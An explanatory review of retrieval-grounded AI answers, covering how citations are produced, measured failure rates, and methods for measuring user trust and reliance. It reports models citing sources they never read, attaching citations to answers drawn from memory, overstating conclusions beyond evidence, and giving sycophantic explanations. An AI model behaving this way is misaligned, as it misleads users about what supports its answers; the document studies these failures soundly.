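# How users perceive and rely on explanations from language models grounded in retrieved evidence

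## What a retrieval-grounded explanation contains and how it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for relevant texts, and a language model then writes an answer with those texts in its input. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries at the top of its results page) and the research assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method is attractive because the model can work "open-book", drawing on the full text of a statute or an article instead of an imprecise memory of its training data.

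These systems usually also show links, passages, past cases, or the model's own account of them to support the answer. This support is the retrieval-grounded explanation, and many people now see one every day. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%.

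### From question to answer

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model inside a plain RAG system, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. They describe every stage of the system, which makes it a better example than commercial products, whose makers disclose little.

Before the search, the system splits its collection, here Wikipedia articles, into passages of roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the question arrives, a ranking formula called BM25 scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Other systems instead compare numerical representations of the meaning of the question and the passages.

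Selection is crude, since the system keeps only the five best-scoring passages. For the Joker question, these included an extract from the article on Heath Ledger, but also the plot summary of a Batman television episode, "Christmas with the Joker", which shares words with the question but is irrelevant to it.

To write the answer, the system puts the question and the five numbered passages into a single prompt, with instructions to use only the passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages don't contain enough information to answer. The model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the Ledger passage at the end of the sentence.

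The model generates that marker as text, just as it generates any other word. Commercial systems seem to work in much the same way. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how AI search assigns citations, uses a prompt modelled on these products that requires a source ID in a fixed format for every factual sentence. Such an instruction puts markers into the answer but doesn't guarantee that they point to the right place. Some other systems write the answer first and then look for matching sources, and some return references tied to exact character positions in the source (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, *Cited but Not Verified*, 2026).

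Last, the interface turns the markers into footnote numbers, links or a side panel, or leaves them out. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers showed references 92% of the time on most topics but only 50% of the time for queries about Covid.

In a web search, the search engine returns titles, addresses and snippets (the short extracts under each result), and the model may open some of the pages before it answers, or none. Research agents, which write long reports, repeat this cycle many times and often split the work between several models, so an early mistake can reach the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces a case in which one of the models invented an entire procedure for a Google cloud service, including the command-line options, and cited the real documentation for it.

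### The parts on the screen

A user may see any of the following.

- The answer itself.
- A model-written explanation, in which the model gives reasons why the answer is right.
- A citation marker, which ties a sentence to a source.
- A retrieved passage, an extract from the source in its original words.
- The full source, usually a click away.
- A retrieved case, a past instance with a known outcome that resembles the one at hand, such as an earlier patient with a confirmed diagnosis.

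The passages, sources and cases exist whatever the model writes, but the model generates the explanation itself. A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each token to fit the text before it. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates text that fits the question, the passages and that answer. Text that fits well will read as a good argument for the answer, but the model generates it without consulting a record of the computation that produced the answer.

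*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, concludes that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that a model's tendency to please the user can produce coherent but misleading reasons.

There is also contrary evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour with and without that model's explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models tried to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

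So these explanations carry information about the model. But about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even in the best cases, and a reader cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is one of the informative ones. It is safest to treat the explanation as an argument for the answer and to check that argument.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude or belief that they can depend on the system or its answer. Reliance is what the user does with the answer, such as accepting it, switching to it or leaving its text unedited.

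Trust and reliance can easily diverge. A student with an essay due at midnight might distrust a chatbot's dates but still paste in the one it gives. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found this pattern in interviews with students. They thought more highly of human experts as sources of knowledge and trusted them more, but relied more on AI, which they found easier to approach.

A rise in one therefore cannot be taken as a rise in the other, and the available data often capture only one of them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs show what users say next but little about their beliefs and later decisions.

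Over-reliance means accepting or acting on a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without ever distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The next section covers formulas that try to separate such luck from judgement.

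### Correct, supported, reliable

Readers can easily take a link beside a sentence as settling three separate questions: whether the answer is correct, whether the cited material, read carefully, backs the statement (its actual support), and whether the source itself is good.

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, showed that an answer can be false even when its source fully supports it. He published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place, with himself at the top of the list. A day later, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his win. Anyone who clicked through to check the answer would have found it confirmed by the fabricated post.

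In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and replied yes, citing an article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The article was official and supported the statement, but it was out of date.

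Khan and Bhuyan produced the opposite failure, a right answer with an irrelevant citation, on the Joker question. They copied four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of the cartoon plot summary and ran the system again. The model gave the same correct answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the five passages. Magesh and colleagues give a legal example, in which a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count such answers as hallucinations and consider them potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the reader has to open and understand a real document to notice the error.

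An answer can be wrong even when it cites an accurate source. Google's AI Overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall's own website, which lists him as an inductee.

An irrelevant citation is sometimes only weak evidence that the statement it accompanies is false. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged individual statements from two models. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. The gap was wider for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, at 94.0% against 85.3%.

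### How often each step fails

In a 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues found that only about half the sentences in AI search engines' answers were fully supported. In a 2024 audit, Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The systems have changed since, and newer studies show more precisely where they fail.

**Search and selection.** The most detailed evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question, 21.8% were relevant on average, and none were relevant for 31% of the questions. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the facts the experts considered essential to an answer.

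The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o, 43.0% for Llama). GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available, and Llama cited 27.4%. Some references (11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's) did not come from any retrieved passage.

Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factual from 68.0% to 62.0%. Both models are old by now, and Kim and colleagues showed that better queries and a filter for irrelevant passages raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval in all nine models they tested. But the two strongest models did no better with the improved retrieval than with none.

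A model can cite a page after reading only its search snippet. Walters and colleagues built a test from 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a warning on a drug label. Using its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered from snippets alone 53.6% of the time. When seven model configurations worked from identical search results, that share ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Answers written from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened the page it cited.

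Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but a follow-up test on 50 sports claims suggests that access to the page also matters. One model, gemma-4-31b, endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page through search and none when the page was already in the prompt.

Agents that write long reports open even less of what they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Qualifications tend to appear in the body of a document, which snippets leave out, and this affected the reports. On every set of questions, a judging model rated at least 22% of each system's conclusions as materially stronger than their evidence, and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The judge is fallible, as a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags. Still,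 giving the agents the full documents and telling them to match claims to evidence cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

**Citation.** Published error rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how studies define an error. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful only when the cited page contradicts the answer. By that standard, Luna, using its own search, failed in 2.6% of answers. Onweller and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported when the source doesn't mention it or is unclear about it. They tested 14 models on research questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made factual support worse. As the limit on tool calls (searches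 and page visits) rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on this measure fell from 79% to 17%, while its links worked as often and stayed as relevant as before.

Citation error rates also differ depending on whether partial support counts as support, so a rate quoted without its definition is close to meaningless. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to existing papers. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support raises the success rate from 37% to 84%, which is within the 78% to 94% range that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes from another benchmark for commercial research tools.

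Walters and colleagues found that when a model gave a source for an out-of-date answer, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. This result may matter more to readers than any of these averages, because in those cases they could have found evidence of the mistake by opening the citation.

**Citations for answers from memory.** A model may also answer from what it learned in training and cite a passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the passage supports the claim, but the answer did not come from the passage. Researchers call this post-rationalization. Some of them call a citation "faithful" only if it shaped the answer, but Walters and colleagues use the term differently.

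Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. They replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. If a model still gave the original fact, it had drawn on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims carried a citation, about the same proportion as claims that did come from the passages. When the false date was only two to five years from the true one, the rates of answering from memory fell by more than a third in the two models that Abbas and colleagues retested. All six models were small and open, so the numbers may not apply to commercial products.

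Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with planted words gives a second estimate. The citation followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on questions from Wikipedia, and in 3% on questions from the wider web. They summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which slightly overstates the result, since nobody plants words in ordinary use. The experiment does show that a small change to the text can move a citation. Three agents with extra training on answering correctly did no better than the model they started from.

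An encyclopaedia entry that gives a date is evidence for that date, however the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues think that how the model arrived at the date matters even to someone who only wants the date, because a passage cannot confirm a claim that was not drawn from it. That seems too strong. But readers can be misled when the model's memory is wrong or stale, because the citation marker looks the same as it does when the memory is correct.

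Oumi, a startup that builds software for detecting unsupported claims, tested the finished answers in Google's AI Overviews, which reflect all the steps together. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 answers written by Google's Gemini 3 model in early 2026 were correct, but only 39% were correct and also had support for every claim. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across versions, Gemini 3 was right more often than its predecessor (94% against 89%), yet the share of answers that were right but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

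The standard is strict, because an otherwise sound answer fails if it contains one unsupported aside. Oumi also checked only the text fragments that the links pointed to, and Google's system may have used other parts of the page. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for. Those are fair points about the exact figures, but they do less to explain why support fell while accuracy rose on the same questions.

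**Source quality.** In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such pages can be accurate, but citing them raises the chance that one model is repeating another's mistake. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cites significantly more sources with low credibility ratings than ordinary search does. In Oumi's sample of 5,380 citations from AI Overviews, Facebook was the second most cited site and Reddit the fourth.

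## How studies measure trust and reliance

An unsupported citation does harm only if someone believes or acts on the sentence it accompanies. Researchers mostly measure belief with questionnaires, and measure action by recording what people do with an answer. A finding such as "citations increase trust" means little unless the reader knows what participants rated or did.

### Questionnaires

Some questionnaires measure trust in a single answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Researchers call what these ratings measure message credibility. The ratings were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also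 score high on the others, was above 0.87. However, a participant who knows little about gun policy can judge the accuracy of a response about gun control only by how it looks. Li and Aral also asked whether participants would share the response with an interested friend, which is closer to action than a rating but still measures only an intention.

Other questionnaires cover the system as a whole. The most widely used, from 2000, has 12 items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) shortens it to three items, which cover whether people can trust the assistant, feel confident in it and find it reliable. This Short Trust in Automation Scale is quick enough to repeat during a task. In tests with 182 and 180 people, the short and long versions gave similar results. Scores were higher when the assistant performed well or acted fairly, and they predicted whether people said they would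 follow its recommendations. But participants read short written scenarios rather than using a system, so these tests cannot show whether the scale predicts behaviour.

Trust ratings also depend on which part of a product people have in mind. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, had 162 crowd workers judge whether an AI had extracted the right answers from news articles about conservation. They then answered the three trust items twice, once about the AI and once about the supporting information shown with its answers. Those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust in the supporting information was almost unrelated to acceptance (0.06).

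Even the first correlation does not show that trust caused acceptance, because participants took the survey at the end. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants who had accepted most of the answers may have inferred from their own acceptance that the AI was accurate.

Studies usually add ratings of confidence, usefulness and workload. Irons and colleagues asked "How sure are you?" after every judgement. At the end, they used four items from a standard NASA workload questionnaire to measure mental demand, success, effort and frustration. They also asked whether the supporting information was useful and easy to use. These ratings matter to product designers because people abandon tools that tire them. But they are poor evidence of good decisions, since a tool that leads people to accept answers without checking them will also feel quick and easy.

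Confidence ratings are informative only when compared with accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with responses from a fictional model called Theta. When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, participants answered correctly 67.2% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 7. When such an answer was wrong, they answered correctly only 21.8% of the time but rated their confidence higher, at 4.92.

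None of these ratings measures perceived support, which is whether the user thinks the cited material backs the statement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians mark whether each cited source supported the system's answer, and reminded them above every item to do so whether or not they believed the answer. Without the reminder, physicians might have marked a source as supportive simply because they agreed with the answer. Some may have done so anyway, because the two judgements are hard to separate.

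Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, offer a ten-item questionnaire on how reliable a language model's output seems. It has two items, one worded positively and one negatively, on each of five topics:

- factual accuracy
- whether the sources can be verified
- logical coherence
- whether the presentation is deceptive
- whether the model responds to correction.

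Scores on the scale range from −1 to +1. Its paired wording reveals when people tick boxes without reading. Trained experimenters gave the scale to 193 people, who completed it 386 times in total after sessions designed to make the model hallucinate. It took 4.2 minutes on average, and its alpha was 0.87. Participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34, sources at 0.18 and honesty of presentation at 0.09.

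This profile is more useful for studying retrieval-grounded explanations than a general trust score, which could not show that people doubted the sources more than the facts. Despite its name, the scale does not detect hallucinations, as Müller and colleagues stress. A model that invented convincing references could score well on sources, and nobody has yet compared the scale's scores with actual error rates.

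Some questionnaires use the word "reliance" for what people report about themselves. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a 20-item scale that covers several habits, including how deliberately students use a model and how critically they check its output. The answers describe how students see their own habits, and students may check less than they think.

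*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares self-reported reliance with behaviour. Participants who said they relied on the system more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people. Self-reported reliance correlated more weakly with use of the system's explanations, at 0.26. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance.

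### Recording what people do

Behavioural measures avoid the gap between what people say and what they do, but each leaves something out.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the system's | Whether the user would have given that answer anyway |
| Acceptance rate | Share of the system's answers that the user accepts as correct | Whether the accepted answers were the right ones |
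| Switch fraction | Of the decisions where the user first disagreed with the system, the share that ended with the system's answer | Whether switching was an improvement |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moved towards the system's, divided by the original distance between them | Whether the advice was worth following |
| Edit distance | Number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the system's text from the user's final text, often relative to length | Whether the edits removed errors |
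| Source clicks | Whether, or how often, the user opened a source | Whether the user read it, and why they opened it |
| Time | Seconds or minutes spent on a question | Whether the user was checking, confused or distracted |

For weight of advice, someone who first guesses 100, sees an estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

Clicks and time are especially easy to misread. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search results clicked on them more and spent less time on them. A click may therefore mean that the reader doubts the answer and wants to check it, or that they like it and want more. Researchers can only tell the two apart by looking at what happens next, for instance whether people who open a source reject more wrong answers.

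Final accuracy is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It doesn't show how users reached the right answer, since they may have followed good advice, ignored bad advice or already known the answer.

### RAIR and RSR

To separate these routes, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the system's advice, and then keep or change their answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the first answer already matches the advice, because if someone agrees with the system from the start and keeps that answer, researchers can't tell from the data whether they relied on the system or on themselves.

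The remaining decisions go into two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

RAIR = decisions where the user began wrong, the system was right and the user switched to its answer ÷ all decisions where the user began wrong and the system was right

RSR = decisions where the user began right, the system was wrong and the user kept the right answer ÷ all decisions where the user began right and the system was wrong

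RAIR and RSR both run from 0% to 100%, and a perfect user would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the system has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

Suppose two groups answer the same yes-or-no questions. In 40 decisions the user's first answer is wrong and the system's is right, and in 20 the user's first answer is right and the system's is wrong.

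| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 70% | 90% |
| RSR | 60% | 20% |
| Right answers gained | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Right answers given up | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Net gain | 20 | 20 |

Average accuracy would be the same in both groups, even though Group B gives up twice as many right answers. That wouldn't matter in a pub quiz, but it would in a clinic, because correcting one patient's diagnosis doesn't help another whose doctor abandoned the right one.

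The example also shows that a net gain proves little. A user who switched every time would gain 40 right answers and lose 20, again a net gain of 20, so neither group did better than blind acceptance. Both groups therefore fail the standard set by Schemmer and colleagues, who call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform both the person alone and the system alone.

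They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from a classifier. Highlighting the words that had influenced the classifier raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR stayed at about 70%. Trust scores hardly differed (4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it), so the change would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

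Other explanations move the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features of the case, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with plausible values from about 1 point or less to more than 20.

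A single combined score can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), so the gain came from decisions where the advice was right.

### When the acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy

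Irons and colleagues measured reliance by comparing how often users accept a system's answers with how often the system is right. By this benchmark, users rely appropriately on a system that is right 70% of the time if they accept 70% of its answers. A rate far from the system's accuracy does reveal errors, because someone who accepts 90 out of 100 answers when only 70 are right must have accepted at least 20 wrong ones. A matching rate is much weaker evidence of appropriate reliance, because users may still have accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

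Take 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and three users who each accept 70.

- The first accepts the 70 right answers and rejects the 30 wrong ones, so all 100 judgements are correct.
- The second picks 70 at random. On average this user accepts 49 right answers and rejects 9 wrong ones, for 58 correct judgements.
- The third accepts all 30 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and rejects the other 30 right ones, for 40 correct judgements.

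Someone who accepted everything without reading would make 70 correct judgements, more than the second and third users, whose acceptance rates look ideal.

A milder version occurred in the CSIRO experiment. One group accepted 71.5% of the answers, almost exactly the benchmark, but judged only 85.7% of them correctly. If exactly 70% of the answers they saw were right, they must have accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones and rejected about 9% of the right ones.

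In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree. They compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could reach while following the system exactly as often as this person did.

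Suppose, for Groups A and B, that the questions contain enough clues for an ideal user to answer correctly in all 60 disagreements. The system alone would be right in 40, so an ideal user would get 20 more right. Both groups got 40 right, so neither did better than the system alone.

Group A followed the system in 36 of the 60 disagreements, correctly in 28 and wrongly in 8. The best possible score with 36 acceptances is 56, because at least 4 pieces of good advice must go unused. Group A therefore lost 4 answers by following the system too rarely and 16 by following it in the wrong cases. Group B followed the system 52 times. The best possible score with 52 acceptances is 48, because at least 12 of them must be of bad advice. Group B therefore lost 12 answers by following the system too often and 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

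Learning how often the system is wrong might be enough for Group B to improve, but it would do little for Group A, whose members need help telling good advice from bad.

The weak point of this method is its comparison with an ideal user, because in real tasks the available information may not be enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, and researchers have to estimate how well anyone could have done. The terms can also be confusing. Guo and colleagues call Group A's behavior under-relying because the group follows the system slightly less than the ideal user would, but the group also accepts 8 wrong answers, each of which is over-reliance in the ordinary sense.

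### What different designs can show

**Asking for an initial answer.** RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without participants' initial answers, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for them. Kim and colleagues did not, so their agreement rates don't show how often Theta changed participants' minds. Participants agreed with Theta's bare answers 78.2% of the time when these were wrong and 67.2% of the time when they were right. Many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly unaided, which is worse than guessing. The higher agreement with wrong answers therefore may not mean that they were more persuasive.

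Kim and colleagues assigned the types of response to questions at random, so prior leanings should balance out. Their study can therefore show whether adding sources or an explanation changes agreement, but agreement in such a study cannot show how many people the system persuaded.

Studies that ask participants for an initial answer differ from ordinary web searches, where people rarely commit to an answer first. Giving an initial answer may also make participants think harder or defend what they wrote. The results probably apply better to a doctor who has already formed a diagnosis than to someone looking up a fact they know nothing about.

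Kim and colleagues prepared Theta's responses in advance. To make the wrong responses convincing, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, then lightly edited the result. Because the responses were prepared, every participant saw mistakes from the same small set, and the researchers could add or remove an explanation without changing the answer. However, participants who wrote a follow-up question never saw a reply.

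Before this experiment, the same researchers had watched 16 people question ChatGPT directly. They saw participants ask for sources and grow suspicious when the model contradicted itself. A live study like that is good for discovering what people do but much worse for measuring how often they do it, since each person may encounter different mistakes.

Neither design shows what happens when people use a commercial search engine for their own purposes. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run experiments on live results, and that they are unlikely to publish their findings.

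When a system is usually right, a study has few chances to observe over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions, but only 48 involved a physician who was right at first and then received wrong advice. With so few cases, the RSR of 64.6% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 for the RAIR of 64.3%. Many researchers therefore raise the share of wrong answers, either by planting errors or by selecting cases that the system gets wrong. Irons and colleagues made 30% of answers wrong, and Kim and colleagues made half of them wrong. Schemmer and colleagues also showed wrong advice half the time, although their classifier was right for 86% of reviews overall.

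Such a study can show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how much a system would help them in practice. The error rate researchers choose can even change which interface looks better. Suppose the system is right in 30 of the 60 disagreements instead of 40, and each group's ratios stay the same. Group A then gains a net 9 answers and Group B only 3. If the system is right in 50, Group B does better, with a net gain of 37 answers to Group A's 31.

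One could therefore take RAIR and RSR from an experiment and recalculate the net gain for a realistic error rate. This works only if people would behave the same way when errors were rarer, and they might well become less careful. Kim and colleagues, and Schemmer and colleagues in their main task, at least did not tell participants which answers were wrong, so participants had less opportunity to learn the artificial error rate.

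Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Participants also had little financial reason to be careful. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, and Schemmer and colleagues added 12 cents for each right answer to a base payment of €5.83. People put more effort into checking when a mistake would have consequences for them, so these studies may overstate how readily people accept wrong answers at work.

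But there are also reasons to expect the opposite error. In the CSIRO experiment, judging the answers was the whole task. Irons and colleagues also discarded responses from participants who appeared not to have used the supporting information, and replaced anyone who did this repeatedly. This design is a sensible way to learn how different kinds of evidence affect people who look at them, but it cannot show how many people would look at the evidence.

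Recruiting professionals solves only part of the problem. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had relevant knowledge, but they were answering written questions, and no patient depended on their answers. Comparisons between two interfaces in the same experiment are probably more reliable than the rates measured for either one, since low motivation affects both. But the comparison may still be unreliable if one interface takes more effort to use, because tired or hurried participants will neglect that one first.

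### Long answers and conversations

Nearly all of these measures assume that the system gives one answer, which is right or wrong. But a chatbot may give six paragraphs of which five are right, or make the case for two options without recommending either. Measures of agreement and switching also don't specify how to score a user who accepts a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation, a problem that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) raise in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

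For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance and comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs. These methods measure how much of a text the user kept, not whether the user should have kept it. Suppose a 200-word reply contains one wrong date. A student who corrects the date and keeps the rest has relied on the reply appropriately, but edit distance would make her look almost completely dependent on it. A student who rewrites every sentence but keeps the date would look independent, even though he accepted the only error.

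Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording which components of an answer a user accepts. This would separate the two students, but someone must first divide the answer into claims and decide whether each is right. As in audits of citations, partly correct claims are hard to score. The claims also need weights, since one wrong dose in a medical answer matters more than ten correct sentences about the drug's history. To calculate RAIR and RSR for each claim, researchers would also need to know what the user believed about it beforehand, and often the user had no view.

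Reliance is also hard to measure in conversations, because there may be no single moment of decision. A model's first reply can shape what the user asks next, so by the end it is hard to tell which ideas were the user's own. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the model's output a user adopts from turn to turn, and whether early suggestions anchor later choices.

One proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome. Relying on the model is appropriate if the user achieves their goal and over-reliance if they don't. Under-reliance is when the user fails without relying on the model and could have succeeded only by relying on it. These definitions can be applied to tasks such as career advice or travel planning, which may have no correct answer to compare with. But outcomes depend partly on luck, so a sensible decision to follow good advice can end badly and be counted as over-reliance.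 Identifying under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the user had relied on the model. A randomised experiment can estimate this for a group, but not for one person.

For factual questions, Ibrahim and colleagues favour controlled studies with planted errors. Researchers would compare how often people accept answers with how often those answers are right, and also record whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues treat heavy reliance with little checking as a possible warning sign, even when the standard measures look fine. This is reasonable, because someone who accepts right answers without checking them may well accept a wrong one too.

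*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) proposes detecting over-reliance from what people do during the conversation. It argues that outcome measures give the same score to a user who weighs a wrong answer carefully and is misled as to one who pastes it in unread, even though the two need different help. Measures specific to one task, such as planning a trip or writing code, are also hard to compare across tasks.

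Similar behaviour can have different causes. An expert may accept an answer within seconds because she recognises it as right, while a novice may do so because he hasn't read it. Researchers will have to check that people who accept answers quickly also accept more planted errors before treating quick acceptance as a sign of over-reliance.

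## What citations do to trust before anyone reads them

A citation marker can make an answer more believable to someone who never opens the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to social proof, the tendency to treat other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right, as when a diner picks the busier of two restaurants. A link may similarly suggest that somebody outside the chatbot supports the answer. The analogy is loose because the diner can see that other people chose the restaurant, whereas a link shows only that a page exists, and the page's author has probably never seen the answer.

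Simply being able to check a source may also reassure people. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone. A link lets readers monitor the chatbot, and they may reason that a system with something to hide wouldn't show its sources. That reasoning is much less sensible for a model, which generates the citation marker as text, than for a person, who risks embarrassment if the source doesn't check out.

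Li and Aral offer a simpler explanation, which they call a "veneer of rigor". Footnotes look like scholarship, so people may give anything with footnotes some of the trust they give scholarship.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because they all predict that a bad citation will raise trust about as much as a good one if readers don't check it. The experiments mostly test that prediction and don't determine which explanation is correct.

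### Zero, one or five citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website. The site passed the questions to GPT-4 and cut the answers to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10. One group saw no citations. For the others, the site searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top result or the top five. Some of these participants instead got random links from earlier participants' questions.

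The model had not used the links to write its answer. The "valid" links were high-ranking search results, and nobody checked whether they supported the answer. Participants saw only numerals, such as [1], unless they hovered over them to see the web address.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The rise from none to one was statistically significant but modest, about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings. The rise from one to five was not significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that one citation may be enough to confirm the answer in people's minds.

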